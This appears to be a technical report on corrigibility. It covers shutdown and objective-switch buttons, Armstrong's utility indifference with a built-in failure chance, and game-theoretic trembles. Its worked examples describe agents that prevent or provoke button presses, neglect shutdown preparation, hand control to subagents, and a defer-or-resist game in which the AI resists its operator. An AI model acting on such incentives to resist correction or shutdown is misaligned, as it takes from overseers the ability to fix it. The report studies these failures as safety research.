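# Building a Small Chance of Failure into an AI's Objective Switch

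## Why a switch that always works leaves a question undefined

An objective switch lets people change an artificial agent's objective by pressing a button. The agent pursues one objective, u, before the press and another, v, after it. In the most studied case, the button is a shutdown button, u describes the agent's ordinary work, and v rewards the agent for stopping safely. But v could also be a corrected version of u. AI safety researchers study these switches because designers don't expect to specify a complicated objective correctly the first time, and they want to be able to fix mistakes in a system that is already running.

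Both u and v are utility functions, which assign a number to every possible outcome, higher for better. An agent that maximizes expected utility multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. This gives the agent a reason to care whether its objective is switched. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on a reference site for AI alignment, explains that a paperclip-making agent will by default resist a shutdown simply because it expects fewer paperclips afterwards, even without a separate wish to survive.

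One family of designs tries to remove the agent's stake in whether the switch works by compensating it. When the switch works, the agent receives the value it would have expected if pressing the switch had left its objective unchanged, so it loses nothing. The designer therefore has to know what value the agent would have expected, or what it would have done, if the switch had failed. If the switch never fails, failure has probability zero, and the ordinary rules of probability do not define what would happen given that failure.

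### A button in three steps

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out the standard small model in *Corrigibility*. (An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it.) The agent takes a first action, observes whether people press the button, and then takes a second action. The first action can change the chance of a press, for instance by alarming the people in charge or locking the door to the room with the button. The agent picks its second action to maximize utility given what it has observed, and it picks its first action knowing how it will choose the second.

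Soares and colleagues want a utility function for this agent that meets five requirements:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if people press the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause the press.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents, including its own successors, only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
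5. Otherwise the agent maximizes u.

In 2015 they knew of no design that met all five requirements, but there are newer candidates. The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) rewards an agent as though it had refused an update, whether or not it did. Hudson says that this meets four of the requirements and that an extension covers the one about other agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has a theorem on exact corrigibility over a single step, for an agent that puts several safety utilities strictly ahead of its task.

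### What a badly set payoff does

The obvious way to combine the two objectives is to score the agent by u if nobody presses the switch and by v if somebody does. If v gives a score of c for shutting down and a lower score for carrying on, any c satisfies the first requirement, because an agent that has seen the press will shut down to get c. The problem arises before the press, when the agent compares c with what it could get under u.

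Suppose the agent has three possible first actions. It can just work, which leaves a 50% chance of a press and is worth 100 under u if nobody presses. It can spend effort on preventing a press, or the same effort on provoking one. Either kind of interference lowers the value of the work to 95.

| First action | Chance of a press | Value under u if nobody presses | Expected utility at c = 20 | Expected utility at c = 100 | Expected utility at c = 200 |
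|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50% | 100 | 60 | 100 | 150 |
| Prevent the press | 10% | 95 | 87.5 | 95.5 | 105.5 |
| Provoke the press | 90% | 95 | 27.5 | 99.5 | 189.5 |

The agent does best by preventing the press at c = 20 and by provoking it at c = 200. It works on its task only in the middle column.

Theorems 1 and 2 of Soares and colleagues generalize the outer columns. Take any action that costs the agent something under u and makes a press less likely. Theorem 1 states that for some threshold, every c below it makes the agent prefer that action to its ordinary one. The proof is bookkeeping. Let m be the value under u of the interfering action if nobody presses, χ its cost compared with normal work, δ the amount by which it cuts the chance of a press, and q the chance of no press under normal work. By interfering, the agent swaps c for m with probability δ and gives up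 χ with probability q, for a net gain of

δ × (m − c) − q × χ.

Making c small enough always makes this positive. In the table the threshold is 95 − (0.5 × 5)/0.4, or 88.75. Theorem 2 gives the corresponding result for actions that lose utility but make a press more likely, and it applies when c is above a threshold, here 101.25. A designer of this agent could therefore set c anywhere between 88.75 and 101.25. The safe range narrows as the utility lost by interfering falls. With a loss of 0.5 rather than 5, it runs only from 98.875 to 100.125. Soares and colleagues suggest setting c to the most the agent could get under u without a press, which is 100 here.

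Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a later theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which starts from assumptions about preferences. Thornley proves that an agent able to influence the button will reliably prevent the press if it prefers its prospects without one, and reliably cause it if it prefers its prospects with one. One of Thornley's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the button, and Thorstad notes that some natural replies deny this. He also argues that getting from the shutdown problem to a risk of existential catastrophe requires substantial further premises and evidence. That is a fair complaint about the larger argument, but it doesn't change the results in the table. An agent with the simple two-part utility function and an easy way of affecting the button will use it if c is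 far enough off.

### Armstrong's remedy

A constant c balances normal operation against shutdown only until the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues imagine a balanced agent that wins the lottery. Its prospects under u jump while c stays the same, so the agent now has a reason to prevent the press. After a heavy loss, it would have a reason to cause one. The payoff therefore has to change with the agent's prospects.

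Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already described a way to do this, which Arbital credits as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem. It uses conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another happens. This equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the event taken as given. With a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Armstrong defines conditional expected utility in the same way. For a set S of possible worlds, U(S) is the agent's expected utility given that the real world lies in S, which is the sum of probability times utility over the worlds in S, divided by the probability of S. He calls a utility function indifferent between two non-overlapping sets, S and T, when U(S) = U(T). Moving probability from one set to the other then leaves the agent's total expected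 utility unchanged.

Armstrong's scenario is a guard with a finger on a detonator, watching an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. The AI would normally plan around the guard. Armstrong proposes changing its motives in only one respect, by making it indifferent to a chance event X that decides whether the explosives go off. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) describes X as an event on the wire between button and device that almost always lets the signal through and very rarely blocks it. In the 2010 notation, X = 1 means the signal arrives and X = 0 means it is blocked.

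The construction sorts possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to the moment of X. Take one such group, E, and split it into E₁, the worlds where X = 1, and E₀, the worlds where X = 0. Worlds in E₀ keep their old utility. Each world ω in E₁ gets a corrected utility

u′(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

Suppose E₀ is worth 80 on average, because the AI survives and carries on, while E₁ contains two equally likely worlds worth 0 and 20, with an average of 10. The correction adds 70 to each world in E₁, so they are now worth 70 and 90, with an average of 80. This works in general because subtracting U(E₁) from every world in E₁ brings their average to zero, and adding U(E₀) raises it to the average of E₀. The agent still ranks the worlds inside E₁ as it did before, but it no longer prefers one branch to the other. Armstrong concludes that its decisions before X will be the same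 whatever the probability of X = 1. It behaves as if the signal were certain to fail, even though it has no false beliefs about the wire.

A single overall correction would be simpler than sorting the worlds by history, but the agent can lose its indifference when it learns something new. The discussion under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an online post on the same proposal, gives an example. An agent's utility is 2 if it survives, 2 if the explosives destroy it but a backup exists, and 0 if they destroy it and there is no backup. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a backup exists. A single correction adds 1 to both of the destroyed cases, so the expected utility of destruction is 2, the same as survival. If the agent then learns that it has no backup, survival is still worth 2 but destruction is worth only 1, so it is no longer indifferent. Separate corrections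 for the two histories add 2 to destruction without a backup and nothing to destruction with one, so the agent remains indifferent after learning that it has no backup.

The choice of comparison event matters as well. Soares and colleagues tried a version of the correction in their three-step model, but they matched the case where the button is pressed to the case where nobody presses it, whereas Armstrong had matched a signal that arrives to one that does not. Their own counterexample is a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10 and the correction raises the pressed case to 10 too. The agent now expects 10 instead of 5, so it builds the arm. In the discussion thread, a commenter used a lottery ticket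 to raise much the same objection to Armstrong's version, then withdrew it. By the time the signal arrives or fails to arrive, the agent has already lost the lottery either way, so the correction cannot turn the loss into a win. This is a good reason to ask what happens when the button is pressed and the switch fails, and not just what happens when nobody presses it.

### Zero divided by zero

The correction contains the term U(E₀), and computing it requires dividing by the probability of E₀. This works for any probability above zero. If the signal fails with probability ε and the failure worlds are worth 80 on average, their probability-weighted total is 80ε, and dividing by ε gives 80, whether ε is one in ten or one in a trillion. If ε is exactly zero, the total and the divisor are both zero, and U(E₀) is undefined because every number x satisfies x × 0 = 0.

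The undefined value of the impossible branch matters because U(E₀) is part of the utility of the worlds in E₁. When the signal never fails, those are the only worlds that can happen once someone has pressed the button, so the utility of every outcome the agent can then bring about includes an undefined term.

Armstrong noticed the problem himself. In the notes after his proofs, he warns that the agent might work out, before X, that X = 0 cannot happen. It would then have to correct the utility of possible worlds by the utility of impossible ones, which means dividing zero by zero. (He labels the numerator as the utility of X = 1, but by his own definitions the missing term is the one for X = 0.) He expected that this might cause errors, depending on the implementation. He advised letting a quantum measurement decide X, because he wanted an event whose probability stays constant whatever the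 agent finds out. A capable agent may learn enough about an ordinary coin toss to reduce the probability it assigns to X = 0 to zero, though Armstrong accepted a toss in chaotic surroundings as a possible substitute. In a 2015 footnote, he added that a designer could set the chance of a blocked signal to zero, but that this might interfere with how the agent computes counterfactuals (what would happen in circumstances that do not arise).

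The 2015 paper also extends the correction from shutdown to a change of objective from u to v, where the same gap appears. The comparison event is now that people press the button and the agent keeps pursuing u, which this report calls the failure branch. An engineer would naturally aim for a switch that works every time, but such a switch would give the failure branch probability zero and leave the agent's compensation for switching undefined.

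### The same gap in games

Game theorists have long dealt with a closely related problem, and some of their vocabulary is useful here. Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to open a bakery on a street that already has one. If she stays away, she gets 0 and the existing bakery's owner gets 2. If she opens, the owner can share the trade, which gives each of them 1, or start a price war, which gives each of them -1. A game tree is a diagram with a branching point for each decision and a payoff for each player at the end of each path. The tree for this example has two branching points, first the newcomer's decision and then the owner's.

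A strategy is a complete plan, with a move for every point at which the player might have to act, including points that play never reaches. "Start a price war if she opens" is a strategy for the owner even if the newcomer never opens. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing only their own. The newcomer staying away while the owner plans a price war is a Nash equilibrium, because she would get −1 by opening, and he gets 2 whatever he plans as long as she stays away. His decision point is then off-path, meaning that the probability of reaching it is zero under the strategies the two are playing. If she did open, a price war would leave him with −1 when he could have had 1. But that case has no weight in his expected payoff, so the plan can still be part of an equilibrium.

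Now suppose the newcomer can open with a large oven or a small one, and the owner sees only that a shop has opened. Because he cannot tell the two situations apart, they form an information set. If she opens with a large oven 20% of the time and a small one 10% of the time, he can work out that a new shop has a large oven with probability 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. If she always stays away, the same calculation gives 0/0, so the equilibrium does not determine what he should believe if a shop opens anyway.

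The failure branch of a perfect switch is off-path in the same sense. An agent that fixes its whole plan in advance loses no expected utility by planning something foolish for that branch, just as the owner loses nothing by planning a price war. An agent that waits to choose until it gets there can still try to maximize u, but it may have no defined beliefs about how it got there. Game theorists often handle this by supposing that players have a small chance of making a move they did not intend, called a tremble. If every move has a tremble, no point in the tree has probability zero. Armstrong's later formula, in *Indifference utility functions*, builds a small chance of failure into the machine itself, so that when people press the button, the objective stays as it was with probability ε. Does this deliberate chance of failure give the missing quantity a definite value, and if so, does it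 work as trembles do in a game?

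## Writing the failure chance into the objective

A deliberate chance of failure does give the missing quantity a definite value, and in the simplest case that value is the same however small the chance is. Armstrong wrote the failure chance directly into a utility function in a short note from 2016, *Indifference utility functions*. Let Press be the event that people press the button, and let u→v be the event that the change of objective goes through. Given a press, the change goes through with probability 1 − ε, so ε is the failure probability. The agent's utility is

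(1 − I(Press) × I(u→v)) × u + I(Press) × I(u→v) × (v + C).

Each I is an indicator function, which equals 1 if the event in brackets happens and 0 if it doesn't. The product of the two is 1 only if people press the button and the switch works, which leaves three cases:

| What happens | Product of the indicators | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | 0 | u |
| People press and the switch fails | 0 | u |
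| People press and the switch works | 1 | v + C |

The compensation term is

C = E(u | Press, failure) − E(v | Press, success).

The first part is the expected value of u given that people press the button and the objective stays as it was. The second is the expected value of v given that they press it and the objective changes. In an earlier post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong compares this kind of compensation to persuading somebody to change jobs. If the payment equals the difference in value between the old job and the new one, the person doesn't mind either way.

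Armstrong's first attempt in that post mistakenly subtracted the expected value of the old objective after the switch. The post's counterexample is a new objective that equals the old one minus 10. The agent would behave identically under both, so the old objective has the same expected value whether or not the switch works, and the compensation is zero. The agent would then lose 10 by switching, so it would resist. Subtracting the expected value of the new objective instead makes the compensation 10, which offsets the loss.

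C can be calculated, although its definition looks circular. It depends on what the agent will do after the press, which depends on its utility function, which contains C. Soares and colleagues answered the same worry about their own correction by noting that it adds the same number to every option for the agent's second action, so it doesn't change their order. If shutting down scores 4 under v and carrying on scores 1, then with C = 6 the totals are 10 and 7, and shutting down still scores 3 more. So one can work out what the agent would do under v, then what v is worth, and then C.

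### Why the failure probability cancels

Armstrong states at the end of his note that C makes the agent behave like a pure u maximizer until the press, but he does not derive this. The derivation below and the numerical examples in the rest of this section are this report's own. The algebra is the same as in Soares and colleagues' proof that their agent won't give up anything to change the chance of a press.

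After a press, the switch fails with probability ε, and the agent then expects E(u | Press, failure). With probability 1 − ε it works, and the agent expects E(v | Press, success) + C. Its expected utility given a press is therefore

ε × E(u | Press, failure) + (1 − ε) × [E(v | Press, success) + C].

Putting in the definition of C turns the square bracket into

E(v | Press, success) + E(u | Press, failure) − E(v | Press, success).

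The two v terms cancel, which leaves E(u | Press, failure) in the bracket. The whole expression is now

ε × E(u | Press, failure) + (1 − ε) × E(u | Press, failure) = E(u | Press, failure).

Both branches have the same expected value, so it makes no difference how the probability divides between them.

Suppose u is worth 10 in the failure branch and v is worth 4 after a successful switch. Then C = 10 − 4 = 6.

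| ε | From the failure branch | From the success branch | Expected utility given a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.99 × (4 + 6) = 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 × 10 = 0.00001 | 0.999999 × (4 + 6) = 9.99999 | 10 |
| 0 | Never happens | 4 + C, with C undefined | Undefined |

In *Proper value learning through indifference* Armstrong suggests a failure chance of 1 in 10^100, and the total there would also be 10.

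The same cancellation applies when people can choose between several new objectives. Suppose they might switch the agent to v, worth 4, or to another objective worth 400. The compensation is 6 for v and −390 for the other, so the agent expects 10 either way. Armstrong proves the general version in the 2015 paper, where compensation from past switches stays in the agent's utility as a constant so that people can change the objective repeatedly. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) has a correction function with the same two parts. One compensates the agent for utility it loses because of a press, and the other stops it from counting in advance what it could gain under the shutdown objective.

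Designers no longer have to guess a payoff for shutdown. In the three-action example from the previous section, normal work was worth 100 under u, and interfering with the button lowered this to 95. If a failed press leaves those values unchanged, normal work is now worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100. Preventing a press and provoking one are each worth 95, regardless of v or how they change the chance of a press, so the agent chooses normal work.

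In the earlier coin-toss example, where heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth 0, the formula also removes the agent's reason to build the arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm, a press happens only on tails. A failed press is then worth 0, so the compensation makes a successful switch worth 0 too. If the failure is independent of the coin, the agent's expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as without the arm.

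However, the formula doesn't make a press worth as much as no press. If a press lowers the agent's utility under u even when the switch fails, for instance because of how people react, the agent still has a reason to avoid one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) has a similar result for a naive scheme that gives the agent, on shutdown, whatever reward it would have expected on reaching the button. That reward doesn't necessarily stop the agent from taking a route around the button.

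### Shrinking the chance to zero

The total stays at 10 as ε gets smaller, so its limit as ε approaches zero is trivially 10. With a single kind of failure that is independent of everything else, lowering ε makes the failure branch rarer but doesn't change what happens in it. The agent's behavior before the press also stays the same, because ε has dropped out of the quantity it maximizes.

At ε = 0, the formula doesn't work because C is undefined. An agent that has already gone through the switch can probably still choose, since it compares 4 + C for shutting down with 1 + C for carrying on, and shutting down scores higher whatever number C is. But an agent choosing its first action needs a value for C, because some actions make a press more likely than others, and to compare them it has to know what a press is worth.

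Suppose the agent expects 10 if nobody presses. If the software happens to fill in C = 0, a press is worth 4 and the agent will try to prevent it. If it fills in C = 20, a press is worth 24 and the agent will try to cause it. A designer could sensibly set C = 6 by hand, because that is its value at every ε above zero, but nothing about the perfect switch itself determines that choice.

### Planning for the failure branch

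Before anybody presses the button, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

P(no press) × E(u | no press) + P(Press) × E(u | Press, failure).

The new objective v appears nowhere in this expression, so the agent plans as though every press will fail, as in Armstrong's 2010 version.

The resulting behavior can look odd, as in a case from one of Armstrong's 2015 proofs. The agent can raise u by a now or by b later, but it knows its objective will change in between. Suppose a = 3 and b = 5. An ordinary u maximizer facing the same switch without compensation would take the 3 immediately, because after the switch it would no longer care about collecting the 5. Armstrong's agent waits, because it considers only the failure branch when planning for a press, and in that branch it would still be pursuing u and would collect the 5. But the switch nearly always works, and when it does,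 the agent gets neither the 3 nor the 5.

The agent won't prepare for its new objective either, if preparing costs anything under u. Suppose it could spend 0.1 of u on getting ready for a safe shutdown, which would raise the value of v after a switch from 4 to 9. Without the preparation, C is 6 and a press is worth 10. With it, C falls to 9.9 − 9, or 0.9, and a press is worth 9.9. So the agent refuses. At ε = 0.000001, it turns down a gain of 5 under v in 999,999 presses out of a million because of a loss of 0.1 under u in the remaining one. (It would also lose the 0.1 if nobody pressed.)

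Armstrong concedes that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain in value now. He calls this a feature, since indifference requires it, but grants that it may be undesirable. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy construction machinery and won't make the slightest sacrifice to ensure that the machines stop on command. They write that Armstrong's version avoids this failure, but the derivation above gives no reason to think so, because v drops out of both versions. Armstrong himself mentions subagents that lack the updating mechanism as an issue that a small change to the design might resolve.

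One possible change is to leave the agent a small stake in its new objective. Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, does this with a number he also calls ε, though it isn't a failure probability. When the agent's objective changes at a set time, it receives a corrective reward equal to the most it could expect under its old reward, minus (1 − ε) times what it expects under the new one. With values of 10 and 4 and ε = 0.01, the correction is 10 − 3.96, or 6.04, and adding the 4 expected from the new reward gives 10.04. This ε doesn't cancel, so the agent keeps 1% of the value of its new reward, enough to make it prefer a better-prepared future when preparing doesn't reduce its old reward. At ε = 0, Armstrong notes, the agent would be willing to delete itself and hand control to a subagent that goes on maximizing the old reward. With a positive ε, however,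 the agent may slightly neglect its present task for the sake of the next one.

Hudson's method rewards the agent as though it had refused an update and adds a small fixed bonus for accepting, which breaks the tie between accepting and refusing. If refusing is worth 10 and the bonus is 0.1, accepting earns 10.1. Armstrong's formula would value both at 10.

Ignoring the likely case has other effects. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* examines a closely related design and finds that an agent that ignores most of the probability will take bad bets and care about what people do after the button fails.

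### What the derivation assumes

The cancellation works with any failure probability above zero, provided both expectations are finite. Armstrong therefore requires either bounded utility functions or an agent that can only produce bounded utility, since C could otherwise be infinity minus infinity. C also has to change with the agent's actions. If it stayed at 6 while the agent found a way to raise the value of v from 4 to 5, a successful switch would be worth 11 and the agent would have a reason to bring one about.

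For E(u | Press, failure) to be the number a designer wants, the failure must meet two further conditions. It must be independent of everything else, including what the agent does, so that the failure branch is a fair sample of the situations in which people press the button and its value doesn't change with ε. It must also be permanent, as in the 2015 paper, where a blocked signal rules out any later switch. If people could press again, the failure branch would usually turn into a successful switch a moment later, and its value would no longer measure what u is worth to an agent that keeps pursuing it.

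The derivation also assumes the agent optimizes exactly, even in a branch it might reach once in a million presses. A cruder optimizer might neglect such a rare case, which limits how small ε can be in practice. Even an exact optimizer has to predict how well it would do under each objective. In *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong warns that this exposes the formula to Löbian problems, the difficulties a formal reasoner has in trusting its own future reasoning.

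Finally, the agent has to know whether the switch worked. Suppose it sees the press but can't tell success from failure, so that the two situations form a single information set and it must do the same thing in both. Shutting down is worth 4 under v and 3 under u, while carrying on is worth 1 under v and 10 under u. C adds the same amount to both options, so the agent compares

3ε + 4(1 − ε) with 10ε + 1(1 − ε).

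The two are equal at ε = 0.3. When ε is above 0.3, the agent carries on after every press, and u is worth 10 in the failure branch. When ε is below 0.3, the agent shuts down after every press, even if the switch has failed, and u is worth 3 in that branch. ε still cancels in the algebra, but it now affects the result through the agent's behavior. As ε approaches 0, the result is 3, the value of u when the agent acts as if it had already switched to v.

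## Does a built-in failure do the work of a tremble?

A built-in failure does part of what a tremble does. It gives the failure branch a positive probability, so an agent that maximizes expected utility from the start has a reason to plan sensibly for that branch. But trembles give every move in a game a positive probability, including moves unrelated to the switch, such as an AI's attempt to resist its operator. A built-in chance of switch failure gives the operator no added reason to plan sensibly for resistance.

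### Mistakes at every move

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, introduced trembles to repair his first equilibrium refinement, a rule that discards some Nash equilibria. That 1965 refinement keeps only the Nash equilibria that are also equilibria in every subgame, meaning every part of the tree that would make a complete game by itself. It rules out the bakery owner's planned price war, but not in the version with two ovens, because neither of the two points in the owner's information set starts a subgame.

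The 1975 definition gets rid of unreached points altogether. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, sets out the formulas. At each information set, the player has a small probability δ of suffering what Selten called "momentary insanity". During such a lapse, every available move has some positive chance of coming out, whatever the player intended. Write s(c) for the probability with which the player means to choose move c, and σ(c) for the probability of c during a lapse. The player then actually chooses c with probability

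(1 − δ) × s(c) + δ × σ(c).

If the chance of a lapse, δ, is 0.02 and a lapse is equally likely to produce either of two moves, a player who always means to choose the first move will choose it 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Lapses at different points are independent. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) expresses the same idea as a minimum probability for every move at every information set. Players can distribute only the remaining probability, which is 98% in this example because each of the two moves has a minimum of 1%.

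Each of these perturbed games has at least one Nash equilibrium. A set of strategies is a perfect equilibrium of the original game if equilibria converge on it when we take one from each game in a series whose minimum probabilities shrink to zero. Selten's *Reexamination* proves that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium if the players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did. Van Damme points out that the definition requires only one series of vanishing mistakes. An equilibrium can pass with one series and fail with another, so whether it passes may depend on how likely the mistakes are relative to each other.

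### Why a positive probability is enough

Trembles work because a strategy that is optimal at the start of a game is also optimal at every information set that play reaches with positive probability.

With the other players' strategies held fixed, let s be a strategy that maximizes one player's expected payoff. Let h be one of that player's information sets, reached with probability p under s. If p is positive, the player's beliefs at h are well defined, because the probability assigned to each point in h is the chance of reaching that point divided by p. Suppose that, given those beliefs, some other way of playing from h onwards would raise the player's expected payoff by d. A new strategy can then use this better continuation from h onwards and copy s everywhere else.

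A player with perfect recall can't confuse a point that comes after h with one that doesn't, so the changed moves come up only when play has passed through h. The new strategy therefore reaches h with the same probability as s, and it earns the same as s whenever play misses h. When play does reach h, it earns d more on average. At the start of the game, the new strategy is better than s by

p × d.

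If d were positive, this would be positive too, and s would not have been optimal. So no better continuation exists.

The proof fails when p is zero, as it was for the owner's price war, because the gain is then 0 × d. Trembles make p positive at every information set. The proof holds even if p is one in a billion, because an exact maximizer avoids any loss, however small.

*Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé, 2025) proves a version of this lemma for perturbed games, along with its converse. A strategy is a best response if it is optimal at every information set that the strategy doesn't rule out. This qualification matters for the switch because an AI can rule out the failure branch by never letting people press the button.

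### Beliefs about how the game got there

Kreps and Wilson (1982) pursued the same goal differently in *Sequential Equilibria*. Their equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and, for each information set, a belief about which of its points play has reached. The strategies must be sequentially rational, meaning that every decision is part of an optimal plan for the rest of the game, given the beliefs. The beliefs must also be consistent, which means that they follow from the strategies by the ordinary rules of probability at any information set that play reaches with positive probability under those strategies, and come from trembles at the rest.

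Take the newcomer who always stays away. Suppose she instead opens with a large oven with probability 2/n and with a small one with probability 1/n. If she opens at all, the chance of a large oven is

(2/n) / (2/n + 1/n) = 2/3.

This is the same for every n. As n grows, her behavior approaches always staying away, and the owner's belief stays at two thirds. It is therefore a consistent belief for an event that never happens. (A series with different relative odds would give him a different one.)

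Sequential equilibrium uses the small probabilities only to work out beliefs. Its strategies must be optimal once the mistakes have vanished, while those in a perfect equilibrium must also be optimal when the mistakes are still there. The difference rarely matters. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, explain that every perfect equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium, and that for any game tree the two definitions pick out the same strategies except at unusual combinations of payoffs.

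Consistency has been more disputed. Kreps and Wilson claimed that consistent beliefs are always structurally consistent, which roughly means that some way of playing the game would produce them. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) showed that this is wrong. Hillas and Kohlberg call the original justification fatally flawed, though they think later work has made consistency look more natural. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) defines, without using trembles, a narrower set of beliefs that are guaranteed to be structurally consistent. Lexicographic beliefs, which rank events of probability zero, also avoid trembles. A built-in failure avoids this dispute, at least in its own branch, because the switch does sometimes fail and the beliefs there follow from ordinary probability.

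### Defer or resist

Suppose an AI can either defer to its operator or resist. If it defers, the operator corrects it, which is worth 1 to the AI and 3 to the operator. If it resists, the operator can fight, which gives both −1, or yield, which gives the AI 2 and the operator 1. This game has the same structure as the bakery example and as a game van Damme uses to show that some Nash equilibria aren't believable. The table gives the AI's payoff first.

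| | Operator plans to fight | Operator plans to yield |
|---|---|---|
| AI defers | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| AI resists | −1, −1 | 2, 1 |

Two of the four combinations are equilibria. In the first, the AI resists and the operator yields. The AI's payoff would drop from 2 to 1 if it deferred, and the operator's would drop from 1 to −1 if she fought. In the second, the AI defers and the operator plans to fight. The AI's payoff would drop from 1 to −1 if it resisted, and the operator gets 3 whatever she plans. The other two combinations are not equilibria, because an AI that expects the operator to yield will resist, and an operator who faces resistance will yield.

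The equilibrium in which the AI defers rests on an empty threat, because fighting would cost the operator 2 if she ever had to do it. She doesn't even need to threaten to fight every time. If she fights with probability q, resisting is worth

q × (−1) + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − 3q

to the AI. This is no better than the 1 it gets from deferring as long as q is at least one third.

With a tremble, the AI means to defer but resists by mistake with probability δ. The operator expects 3(1 − δ) − δ if she plans to fight and 3(1 − δ) + δ if she plans to yield. Yielding is better by 2δ, which is the lemma's p × d with p = δ and d = 2, so she plans to yield at any δ above zero. The AI can work this out, so it resists on purpose. If she also has a small chance η of fighting by mistake, resisting is worth 2 − 3η to the AI, which is more than 1 for any η below one third. As the chances of a mistake shrink to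 zero, the only equilibrium left is the one in which the AI resists and the operator yields.

This result is worse for the operator, who now gets 1 instead of 3. But a refinement is used to test whether a prediction is believable, not to improve outcomes. Here it shows that the operator shouldn't count on deference that depends on a threat she wouldn't carry out.

### The same game with a failing switch

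This example has no trembles, but the switch is unreliable. When the AI defers, the operator presses the button, and the objective changes with probability 1 − ε and stays the same with probability ε. A failure leaves the operator with 0 instead of 3. The AI gets 1 if the switch works. If the switch fails, the AI can pursue its old objective well and get 1, or badly and get 0.

The first case is an AI that plans to defer. With ε = 0.01 and its payoff after a successful switch held at 1, its expected payoff is 1 if it has a good plan for the failure branch and 0.99 if it has a bad one. If the switch never failed, both plans would give it 1. The lemma therefore applies to the failure branch with p = ε and d = 1, as it would with a tremble. The AI's behavior there becomes determinate, meaning that its objective and the design leave no arbitrary choice. Armstrong's compensation term requires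 this effect of a tremble.

The operator's threat is different because she chooses between fighting and yielding only after the AI has resisted, and a failing switch never leads to that choice. The table shows what she expects when the AI intends to defer.

| Version of the game | Operator's expected payoff if she plans to fight | Operator's expected payoff if she plans to yield |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes or failures | 3 | 3 |
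| AI resists by mistake 1% of the time | 2.96 | 2.98 |
| Switch fails 1% of the time after the AI defers | 2.97 | 2.97 |

In the last row, both plans are equally good, so she can still plan to fight. The AI gets 1 from deferring and would get −1 from resisting, so it prefers to defer. The empty threat survives, even with ε at 0.5.

A chance event can have the same effect as a tremble at an information set if it leads play to that set. Suppose a hardware fault made the AI resist after it had deferred, and the operator couldn't distinguish this from deliberate resistance. She would then face her decision with probability ε. Planning to fight would lower her expected payoff by 2ε, so she would drop the threat, just as she does with a tremble. But a switch that fails by leaving the objective unchanged leads play only to the failure branch.

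Even there, the built-in failure is not enough by itself. In the equilibrium where the AI resists, nobody uses the switch, so the failure branch has probability 0 × ε = 0. The AI can still calculate what deferring would be worth, because the switch would then fail with probability ε. But its plan for the failure branch no longer affects its expected payoff, so a bad plan can be part of the equilibrium again. Trembles would fix this too, because if an AI that meant to resist deferred by mistake with probability δ, the failure branch would have probability δ × ε.

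### Chance events and players' mistakes

Game theorists usually represent chance in a game tree as an extra player called Nature, which moves with fixed probabilities and has no stake in the result. In Dilmé's setup, as is common, every move by Nature has a positive probability from the beginning, and trembles affect only the other players. Whether the switch fails is a move by Nature, so building in a chance of failure changes the game itself. A theorist who wants to know what happens after an unexpected move by the AI still has to add trembles to the new game.

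*Rational Consensus* (2020), which deals with agents that may break down, defines a probability distribution for real failures and a separate system of beliefs for information sets off the equilibrium path. Apart from the distribution over failures, its definition of equilibrium is the same as Kreps and Wilson's. This is good evidence that real failures don't generally remove the need for beliefs about impossible events.

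The cause of a surprise also affects what people should infer from it. In Selten's model, a mistake is a momentary lapse, so an operator who sees the AI resist by mistake should still expect it to act rationally from then on. Van Damme reports a long dispute over whether it is reasonable to expect this of a player who has just acted irrationally. Dilmé analyzes the alternative, in which players can make mistakes about whole plans. In his two-player game, the first player can stop, which gives each player 2, or go on. The second can then stop, which gives each player 1, or go on. If both go on, the first player chooses between payoffs of 3 each and 0 each.

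If mistakes happen at single moves, the second player expects the first to choose sensibly at the end, so both go on and get 3. Now suppose that the first player plans to stop, but 1% of the time mistakenly follows a plan of going on and then choosing nothing, and 0.01% of the time a plan of going on and then choosing 3 each. If the second player gets to move, the chance of a good ending is only 0.0001/0.0101, or about 1%. Going on is then worth about 0.03 to the second player and stopping is worth 1, so the second player stops. The first player therefore does best by stopping immediately. Every plan has a positive probability, but the players still reach an outcome that isn't subgame perfect.

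Like the second kind of mistake, a failed switch has lasting effects, since the AI doesn't return to the new objective at its next move. But the AI isn't irrational. It pursues the old objective, u, as competently as before, so if the switch fails, people should expect it to plan well for u.

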